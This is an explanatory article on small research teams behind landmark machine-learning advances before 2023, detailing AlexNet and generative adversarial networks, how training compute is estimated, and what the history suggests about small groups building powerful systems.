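# Small teams behind landmark machine-learning advances before 2023

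## What counts as a small team and how training is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Between 2012 and 2022, groups of about ten people or fewer made several of the advances that shaped the field, using far less hardware than the largest companies had at the time. This history is relevant to the AI safety question of whether a few people with cheap machines could build a dangerous system, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon or one that might escape its operators' control.

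The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but it also describes cheaper ways to train and copy models, which increasingly allow people with fewer resources to build powerful ones. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public data on the field, expects most capabilities of the leading models to be widely available within a year of their first appearance. How reassuring or worrying the older cases are depends on what "a few people with cheap machines" meant in each, and the phrase covers several quite different situations.

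### Neural networks and the chips that train them

All the cases involve neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from layers of simple units loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights, together with a smaller set of similar numbers, are the network's parameters. Connecting every unit in a layer of 1,000 to every unit in another layer of 1,000 takes a million weights, and large language models have billions of parameters.

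A training program sets these parameters automatically. Before training, a network shown a photograph of a cat gives a useless answer. The program measures how wrong the answer is, works back through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. It then repeats the process with the next batch of examples, and may continue for weeks. In an image network, the early layers come to pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Researchers call the calculation from input to answer the forward pass, and the one back through the layers the backward pass.

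A method is an idea or technique for building or training networks, and anyone can use it once someone publishes it. A system is a trained model that people can run. A rival who wants their own normally has to pay for the training again, unless the model has open weights, meaning its developer has published the parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

Training consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor is poorly suited to this work because each of its cores has a lot of circuitry for running varied programs with complicated branching, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has hundreds or thousands of simpler cores that do the same arithmetic at the same time. Manufacturers developed GPUs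 to draw computer graphics, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits the huge, competitive video game market with driving down their price.

Estimates of the gain from that period vary. Schmidhuber gives a factor of 50 and more. Yoshua Bengio, in *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012), reports routine speed-ups of 4 to 40 times for large networks on 512-core machines. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) gives up to 100 times for carefully designed code. Much of the spread probably comes from how well people programmed the cards. Large networks had been taking weeks, months or even years to train on ordinary processors, so for a while these consumer cards were some of the best research equipment in the field. A hundredfold gain cuts a year of training to less than four days.

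Google designed its own chip for machine learning, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Nvidia now sells GPUs made for data centers. One of these is the H100, released in 2022. People commonly express a data center's computing power as the number of H100s that would match it.

### Counting the arithmetic

The number of chips used is a poor measure of training when the chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the average peak speed of the GPUs in published research at 1.6 trillion operations per second in 2012 and 366 trillion in 2021. The later figure is for less precise numbers, which are usually good enough for training. One GPU could do over 200 times as much arithmetic in a day in 2021 as in 2012.

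Researchers measure training by counting arithmetic operations. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, usually for the final run only. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the similar names often cause confusion.

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

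training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The European Commission (2025) offers this formula to companies in its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, because some duties under the law depend on training compute. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed. The share of peak speed achieved in training is harder to determine. No chip runs at its rated speed for long, because it sits idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, on H100s. Less experienced developers can fall well below that range. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model of the same name, gives an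 average of about 21%, and only 8% in one stage of training. An outsider who assumed 40% for that model would overstate its training compute by nearly a factor of two.

For language models there is a second route, which needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and text that the model goes through twice counts twice. The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token, added up over the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. In each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. Each of these two steps takes about as much compute as the forward pass, which adds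 another 4 FLOP. The rule is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Some recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those only the active parameters count.

The formula also shows why parameter count alone is a poor measure of size. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much.

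To see how the two estimates fit together, suppose in an invented case that a language model with 1 billion parameters trains on 60 billion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10¹⁰, or 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the team has ten chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that peak, the chips together deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the total compute by this speed, as *DES-LOC* (2025) does to predict training times, gives 900,000 seconds, or about 10.4 days. A single H100, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, would take about as long if it also achieved 40% of its peak.

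The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ten hypothetical chips would need about 40,000 years to complete it.

Rough estimates are good enough for gaps of that size. Epoch AI treats even the "confident" figures in its database as accurate only to within a factor of three, and the "speculative" ones to within a factor of about thirty. A threefold error matters little when two models differ by a factor of a million, but a great deal when someone claims that one team trained twice as efficiently as another.

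A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Bengio and colleagues attribute recent progress more to refinement after the main training run and extra computation while a model is answering than to larger models.

### Three measures of smallness

"Small team" can mean any of three things, and a team can be small by one measure and large by another.

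The simplest measure of a team's size is the number of people. A small team has about ten people or fewer doing the core work, whether they are independent, at a university or inside a large company. In a volunteer group with hundreds of members, only those who trained the model in question count. By this standard, a handful of Google employees are a small team, even though they have Google's machines, software and colleagues to support them.

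The hardware for a final training run is "modest" if it was far below what the largest developers used that year, and the label is useful only alongside the actual chips and days. The final run is also the last step of a longer search. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million, roughly 10%, on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, producing artificial training data and other research. These are estimates for one company in one year, and the 10% may not apply to a university group in 2014. A competitor who knows what worked can skip most of the search and repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

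The resources a team takes from others are the hardest of the three to measure. They may include labeled images, free software, published methods, borrowed machines, or the parameters of a model somebody else trained. The usual accounting covers only some of these. The Commission and Epoch AI both add the compute used to train reused parameters to a new model's total. The Commission leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments that produced only knowledge. It also leaves out the "teacher" in distillation, in which developers train one model on a stronger one's outputs.

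Distillation can make a team look small by some measures but not by others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models by refining existing ones with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. A couple of students could do this on rented chips. Their team would be tiny by headcount and hardware, but their work would depend on two training runs that other people had paid for, one for the model they refined and one for the model that supplied the examples. Distillation also needs an existing teacher model, according to the same report, so it cannot by itself surpass the best models of the day.

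This third measure probably matters most for the question about danger. If a team used only resources that were free to everyone, another small team could have done the same, and perhaps still can. A team's size is much weaker evidence of what outsiders can do when the team relied on an employer's data center.

### Four kinds of landmark

The word "breakthrough" causes a similar muddle, because it covers at least four sorts of achievement.

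One kind of advance is a new method. A small problem is often enough to show that it has promise, so the first test can require very little data and computing. Another kind is a demonstration that an old idea works, in which a team takes a method that most of the field has rejected or ignored and gets results that others cannot dismiss. The team needs enough data and computing for the method to start outperforming others, and that amount may be far beyond a small team's means or, at the right time, just within them.

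A replication is an independent rebuilding of a system whose developer did not release it. People attempting one have a large advantage because they know the system can be built and usually have a published description of it. If they succeed, more people have an ability that already existed. A public release goes further by giving a working system to anyone with an ordinary computer, and it costs almost nothing, however much the model cost to train.

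These achievements carry different risks. A small team's new idea may not lead to anything dangerous until a company with a lot of hardware adopts it, and any dangerous system would then belong to the company. Replications and releases spread abilities that someone has already had the chance to examine. A demonstration comes closest to the original worry, because a small group can overtake everyone else with little warning.

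Five cases between 2012 and 2022 cover all four kinds, and some belong to more than one. They are AlexNet, a network that recognized objects in photographs; generative adversarial networks, a way to train networks to produce realistic images; the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, together with the first GPT; Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download; and the language models of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to rebuild OpenAI's GPT-3. Each is included because it had a large influence on later work, a small team did its core work, and there is a fair amount of public information about the people and machines involved. All five are successes picked in hindsight, so they can show what small teams have done but not how often small teams succeed.

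## AlexNet: three people and two gaming cards, 2012

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs by what they show. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2012 it won the best-known contest in image recognition by a wide margin. The result showed that this type of network, which dated from the 1980s, worked. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Hinton and two other pioneers recalling that most of computer vision had largely abandoned such networks.

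### The contest

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010. The organizers gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million training photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, and then tested the programs on photographs whose labels they kept secret. Some categories were hard to tell apart, such as the 120 dog breeds included from 2012 on.

For each test photograph, a program named five categories. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the five, and random guessing gives an error of 99.5%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that programs were allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label. A picture labeled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program limited to one guess could be marked wrong for correctly naming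 the apple.

The winning error in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. The leading entries in those years relied on features people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in each small patch of the image, and used machine learning to choose a category from those features. In 2012 the Toronto team had an error of 15.3%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, and the other four teams did worse.

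Some accounts give the winning error as 16.4% rather than 15.3%, and both figures are right. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single network had an error of 18.2%, and that averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced it to 16.4%. Adding two more networks, which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images, reduced it to 15.3%. The usual training time given for the two gaming cards, five to six days, is for one network. Training five would have kept the same computer busy for about four weeks, and for the other two, a single pass through the larger collection took about twelve times as much work as a pass through the competition's training images. One network alone would still have won by eight percentage points.

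The organizers changed some of the categories between years, so the fairest comparison uses the 2010 photographs, for which the answers are public. The best entry in 2010 got 28.2% of them wrong, the best method published between then and AlexNet got 25.7%, and AlexNet got 17.0%.

### How the network works

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. AlexNet takes in a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Connecting every one of them to every unit in a layer of 1,000 would take about 150 million weights, more than twice as many as the whole network has.

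Convolution avoids this problem by using the same few weights across the whole image. A filter in the first layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, 363 in all. The program lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the image. A high sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge at a certain angle. Once training has produced a filter that detects such an edge, it works anywhere in the image. The first layer's 96 filters have fewer than 35,000 weights in total.

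Four more convolutional layers follow, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, each applied to the previous layer's output. After the first, second and fifth layers, the program keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 square of the output. This step, called max-pooling, shrinks the grid and makes the exact position of a feature less important. The last three layers are fully connected, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. The program converts the final 1,000 outputs into probabilities, one for each category, and the five most probable categories are its predictions.

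The network has eight layers and about 60 million parameters. According to the layer-by-layer figures in *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), the convolutional layers hold less than 4% of the weights but do 92% of the arithmetic. They also mattered more than their share of the weights suggests. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about two percentage points.

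To turn a unit's sum into its output, many earlier networks used S-shaped functions such as tanh, which level off when the input is large. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight slightly makes almost no difference to the output, so the training program gets little guidance and learning slows down. AlexNet's units pass on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

f(x) = max(0, x)

A unit of this kind is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Hinton had already studied them with another student. In a test, a smaller network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh units. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older functions.

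A network with 60 million parameters can fit 1.2 million training photographs by memorizing accidental details, and then do badly on new pictures. This is called overfitting, and the team used two main methods to reduce it. One was data augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training images. The program cut random 224 × 224 pixel patches out of slightly larger photographs, flipped half of them left to right and shifted their colors a little. Cropping and flipping alone gave 2,048 versions of every photograph. These versions overlap heavily, so they help far less than 2,048 new photographs would, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network. Making them added no training time, because the computer's main processor prepared them while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch.

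The other defense against overfitting was dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced earlier that year. Each time the network processed a training image, the program switched off about half of the units in the first two fully connected layers, chosen at random. A unit could not rely on particular other units, so it had to learn features that were useful in many combinations. After training, the program kept all the units on and halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

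The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each of two cards. Because exchanging data between cards takes time, he had them do it only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer took input from both cards, while the second, fourth and fifth used only what was already on their own card. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in most layers. The split also led the first-layer filters on one card to respond mostly to color in every run, while those on the other card mostly ignored it.

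### A year of retuning

According to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who was unusually good at getting speed out of graphics cards, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky used a computer with two cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Over the next year he kept adjusting the network's settings and retraining it until it beat its competitors. Hinton later credited Sutskever with the idea and Krizhevsky with making it work.

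Each run went through the training photographs about 90 times. Krizhevsky watched the error on a separate set of images and, whenever it stopped falling, manually cut the size of the weight adjustments to a tenth. At five and a half days per run, one computer could complete about 66 runs in a year. He probably stopped many runs early, and nobody has published a count, but the search could easily have used dozens of times as much computing as training the final network. It was still affordable because the main costs were electricity and a student's time.

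### Estimating the training compute

AlexNet is a good case for comparing the two ways of estimating training compute, because the team published both the hardware and the design. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, and five and a half days is about 475,000 seconds, so at peak speed the total would be:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 475,000 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

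The other way is to count the operations in the network. The rule for language models, 6 FLOP per parameter per token, does not carry over to images. Applied to AlexNet with photographs in place of tokens, it gives about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of twelve, because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times per image. The count has to go layer by layer. The second layer, for example, has 186,624 outputs, and each takes 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 multiplications, for a total of 224 million. All eight layers together need about 724 million multiplications per image, each followed by an addition, which comes to 1.45 billion FLOP. The backward pass brings the total to three times that:

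1.2 million images × 90 passes × 1.45 × 10⁹ FLOP × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Published operation counts for a single image differ by about a factor of two. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) gives 1.42 billion, while Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives 0.77 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from how operations are counted. Some software, as Epoch AI warns, counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Doubling the lower figure gives 1.54 billion, which is within about 10% of the other. Using these two figures, the total is between 4.6 and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

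The operation count is about 31% of what the cards could have done at peak speed, which is believable for 2012. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% of peak in its tests of convolutional networks on single GPUs, and two cards that have to exchange data should be near the bottom of that range. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how training compute has grown, assumes 33% and estimates 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from the hardware and 4.7 × 10¹⁷ from the operations. The close match is partly luck, since OpenAI expects such estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

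An H100 running at 40% of its peak could do the arithmetic for AlexNet's training in about 20 minutes, and the training run for Grok 4 was about a billion times larger. Google ran a neural network experiment on thousands of processors in 2012, so AlexNet's hardware was modest by comparison even then. But most of the prominent results that OpenAI lists for 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, and OpenAI includes AlexNet among those that used a lot of compute for their time. Krizhevsky and colleagues called it one of the largest convolutional networks anyone had trained. A student with two gaming cards could work at close to the largest scale in the field in 2012, mainly because hardly anybody was using more compute.

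### What the team inherited

AlexNet was a very small project by headcount and hardware, but it relied on much larger resources built by others, the most expensive of which was the data. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building ImageNet in the mid-2000s, aiming to cover most objects that have an English name. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she first planned to hire undergraduates to check the images, until she and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Li could afford to have three people look at each of 14 million images, though she later wrote that the project kept her lab "on the knife-edge of our finances." Russakovsky and colleagues found only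 five labeling mistakes when they checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand.

The team also depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running non-graphics calculations on graphics cards. Nvidia announced it in 2006 and spent heavily on it, which dismayed investors. Hinton's group used it for speech recognition in 2009. Hinton then told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards and asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

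Krizhevsky also had a training program to build on. He had already written cuda-convnet, which trained convolutional networks on a GPU, and had used it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. For ImageNet, he extended it to use more than one GPU.

AlexNet's design came largely from Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s and then developed convolutional networks for reading handwriting. Banks were using them to process checks by the mid-1990s. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many parameters, with few other differences in architecture, according to Understanding AI. ReLUs, dropout and the split between cards were real changes, but they mostly made it possible to train a network of that size.

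Any team in the contest could download the photographs, buy graphics cards that ran CUDA from an ordinary shop, and read LeCun's designs, which had been in print for years. The Toronto team had no employer's data center and no private data. It stood out for its skill with GPUs and for a conviction that few others in the field shared.

### How close others were

If the ingredients were available to everyone, another group might have been about to do the same thing. The best candidate is a laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, where Jürgen Schmidhuber worked. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) describes convolutional networks that the group trained on four gaming cards, two of them GTX 580s, in days instead of months. The networks had the best published results on three standard sets of small images, including CIFAR-10.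 The paper mentions earlier GPU versions from 2006 and 2009, but the Lugano version was more flexible.

That summer an improved system from the same laboratory won a traffic-sign recognition contest. It misclassified 0.56% of the images, compared with 1.19% for people, as Schmidhuber reports in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*. Hsu credits the Swiss network with four contest wins in 2011. That date is probably wrong for some of them, since Schmidhuber's own chronology, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), dates wins on brain tissue and breast cancer images to 2012. The Toronto team cited the Swiss work and compared their two-card layout to one of its designs.

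More than a year before AlexNet, the idea of training large convolutional networks on gaming cards was public, and networks trained this way had won at least one contest. But nobody had shown that the method would work on varied, full-size photographs. AlexNet's input images had 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 pictures, and it had to sort them into a thousand categories rather than ten. Many computer vision researchers could reasonably doubt that success on digits and road signs would carry over.

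AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet was not more than ten years ahead of the trend in the contest. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, to 25.8%. At that pace, reaching AlexNet's 16.4% would have taken about four years rather than one, which would put AlexNet about three years early. A trend based on two contests is a weak guide, though, and the runner-up in 2012 did no better than the winner of 2011, so the older methods may already have been reaching their limits.

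In the 2013 contest, most entries used deep convolutional networks, and nine of them beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate without extra training data. The University of Oxford's team went from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year, on the same test images. The winning entry, at 11.7%, listed one contributor, Matthew Zeiler. These results show that the nine teams already had enough skill and hardware and had lacked only a reason to try. They don't show that the teams were about to discover the method on their own, since all of them could read the Toronto paper and download cuda-convnet.

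On balance, someone else would probably have had a similar result within a year or two, most likely the Swiss group or one of LeCun's students. The best argument against this is that nobody else tried. ImageNet was available from 2009, and the contest ran twice without a deep learning entry before 2012, when there was only one. Li, who ran the contest, wrote that most people saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact." The Toronto team brought the date forward, and its choice of a famous contest made the result hard to ignore. The warning signs had been in print for more than a year and most specialists discounted them, which is significant for anyone worried about sudden advances by small groups.

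### What happened to the team and the method

Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence in October 2012. Some senior researchers in the audience were unconvinced, but LeCun stood up and called it a turning point. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, and within months Google bought it for $44 million. Google gained the three researchers and the rights to AlexNet's code, but the method was already public. Error rates in the contest kept falling. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organizers retired that part of the contest.

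In March 2025, after five years of negotiation, the Computer History Museum in California and Google released the original 2012 source code for AlexNet. The code was by then mainly of historical interest, because researchers had been rebuilding AlexNet from the published description for more than a decade.

They had also found ways to get the same accuracy with much less compute. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, trained a modern copy of AlexNet and measured how much compute later networks needed to match it. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet-b0 needed one forty-fourth as much. It took 4 passes through the photographs instead of 90, and about half as many operations per image. The compute required had halved every 16 months on average, faster than chips improved under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. *Increased Compute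 Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a later estimate that the compute required for image recognition halved every nine months. If EfficientNet-b0 had used Krizhevsky's two cards as efficiently as AlexNet did, it would have matched AlexNet's accuracy after about three hours of training.

The figure of 44 is imprecise. The copy of AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that if the original team had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. They also count only the final training run, which leaves out the compute used in the automated search for EfficientNet's design. On the other hand, nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet, or whether they could have matched it at all, so the largest gain may have come in 2012. The figure is also hard to apply to other systems.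 Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that in language models the savings from better methods depend heavily on how much compute the developer uses and which older method serves as the baseline.

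## Generative adversarial networks: an idea tested in one evening, 2014

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn together to produce realistic images. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The discriminator estimates whether a picture is real or came from the generator, and its estimates guide the generator's training. Ian Goodfellow, who was finishing a doctorate at the University of Montreal, thought of the method during an argument in a bar in May 2014 and had it working the same night. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) described it a few weeks later. By 2024 the paper had more than 85,000 citations, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024).

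Unlike AlexNet, GANs were a new method, and a very small problem was enough for the first test.

### Why making pictures was hard

A generative model of images learns how likely different pictures are in a collection, which statisticians call the collection's probability distribution, and then produces new pictures with the same likelihoods. An image-recognition program trains on photographs labeled with the right answer, but a program that generates faces has no comparable answer to learn from.

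Penalizing a network for its distance from a single correct picture works badly when many pictures would be correct. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) gives the example of predicting the next frame in a video of a turning head. The head could move to any of several slightly different positions, and a network that minimizes its average error blends them, so the eyes blur and the ears almost disappear.

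Researchers had ways around this, but most were slow. Boltzmann machines, the best-known generative networks of the previous decade, relied on Markov chains both during training and afterward. A Markov chain starts from some picture and repeatedly changes it at random, following rules that should eventually yield a fair sample. This can take a very long time, and there is no clear test of whether the chain has run long enough. Goodfellow's team told reviewers at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that the resulting approximations became too inaccurate in large models, so these methods had gained little from GPUs.

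Another family of models generated images one pixel at a time. Each pixel depended on all the earlier ones, so a GPU could not compute them all at once. WaveNet, a 2016 speech system of this type from Google's DeepMind, needed two minutes of computing for one second of sound. The variational autoencoder, which other researchers introduced shortly before GANs, produced a picture in one step, but its pictures tended to be blurry. A GAN's generator also makes the whole picture in a single forward pass, and most people in the field came to think its results looked better.

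### A game between two networks

The generator G takes a list of random numbers, z, and outputs a picture, G(z). The discriminator D takes a picture, x, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training both networks revolves around one quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so V is at most zero. It is close to zero when the discriminator gives real pictures values near 1 and generated pictures values near 0. The training program adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and his co-authors compare the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters, each improving because the other does.

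In the 2014 experiments, the program alternated between the two networks:

1. It generated a batch of pictures, took an equal number of real ones, and shifted the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raised V.
2. It generated a fresh batch and ran it through the discriminator. It then worked back from the discriminator's estimates to the pixels, and from the pixels into the generator, to find how each of the generator's parameters affected the result. It shifted only the generator's parameters, in the direction that made the pictures seem more real.

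The generator never receives real pictures and learns about them only through the discriminator. The method also needs no labels, so nobody has to pay for annotation like ImageNet's.

In practice, the team changed the generator's formula to strengthen its training signal early on, when the generated pictures are so bad that the discriminator might give them a 1% chance of being real. The discriminator computes this probability, D, by putting a score through an S-shaped curve. At 1%, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that score is only −0.01, so trying to lower log(1 − D) gives the generator almost no guidance. The team had the generator raise log D instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. This makes the signal 99 times stronger and leaves the game's solution unchanged.

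### Why the best generator copies the data

Suppose the generator stays fixed and the discriminator becomes as good as it can be. A particular picture x has probability p_data(x) in the real collection and p_g(x) among the generator's pictures, so it contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the best possible discriminator:

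D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

In an invented example, a collection of pictures is 60% cats and 40% dogs, and a generator makes perfect pictures, but 20% are cats and 80% are dogs. The discriminator's best estimate of the probability that a picture came from the collection is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 for a cat and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33 for a dog. Because cats get higher values, training pushes the generator toward making more of them. When 60% of its pictures are cats, both values are 0.5 and the discriminator can do no better than guess at random.

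With the best discriminator, V is −1.21 for the faulty generator and −log 4, or about −1.39, for the corrected one. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that no generator can go lower. They show that, with the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the real and generated distributions differ. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the generator reaches the minimum only by matching the real distribution exactly.

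The proof that training converges assumes that it can change the generator's distribution directly, but real training changes a network's parameters. A NIPS reviewer objected that the result did not cover realistic situations. The conference version of *Generative Adversarial Nets* concedes that "the proofs do not apply" to real networks, stating this more plainly than the June preprint does. The team defended using the method in practice on the grounds that it had worked.

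### An hour's work

MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) helped popularize the story that Goodfellow came home from the bar, coded into the early hours and found that his program worked the first time. His own account, in Bauman's interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), is less heroic and more useful.

Goodfellow had the idea at a farewell party for himself and another student, about two weeks before the NIPS deadline. Some friends wanted to train a generator by comparing statistics of its pictures with those of real ones: the average brightness, the correlation between every pair of pixels, and the product of every triplet. They asked Goodfellow how to program the triplets. A picture of only 1,000 pixels has about 166 million triplets, and he told them no clever programming would fit that many into a GPU's memory. He suggested having a second network learn a thousand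 or so features worth comparing. His friends replied that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the loop.

Goodfellow tried the idea at home anyway, staying up for about an hour. He used an image classifier from an earlier paper as the discriminator and inverted a copy of it to make the generator. The only new code he needed was a short piece that reversed the learning signal and passed it back to the generator. The first run, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, produced recognizable digits in two minutes.

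Goodfellow could test the idea in an hour partly because people in his laboratory had been building generative models for years, at first in the hope that this would help networks classify images. They had Theano, a free software library that turned mathematical formulas into programs for GPUs, and Goodfellow had his own tools for changing experiments quickly. He was also lucky that the best settings from his earlier classifier, which he copied, suited the new problem. A network has dozens of settings, such as the size of each layer and of each adjustment, and researchers often try dozens of combinations on a cluster of computers before anything works. If his first run had failed, his friends would have seemed to be right.

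The next day Goodfellow asked the laboratory who wanted to write a paper, and eight authors finished it in two weeks. One was Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*. The paper depended on a Theano feature that did not yet exist, and Frédéric Bastien, a laboratory employee who was not an author, completed the feature in time. This account is Goodfellow's recollection eleven years later, but the 2014 preprint supports part of it. Its acknowledgments include Bastien, for rushing the feature, and the bar, Les Trois Brasseurs, for "stimulating our creativity."

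The preprint's acknowledgments also list Compute Canada and Calcul Québec, which provide computers to researchers. The preprint gives no chip counts or training times, so nobody can estimate the training compute as they can for AlexNet. The two-minute run suggests that any student with a GPU could have run at least the first test.

### Weak evidence for a strong idea

The team trained GANs on MNIST, on the Toronto Face Database and on CIFAR-10, the tiny color pictures that Krizhevsky had used before ImageNet. They reported scores for the first two sets, where higher is better:

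| Method | Handwritten digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1,909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2,110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1,890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2,057 ± 26 |

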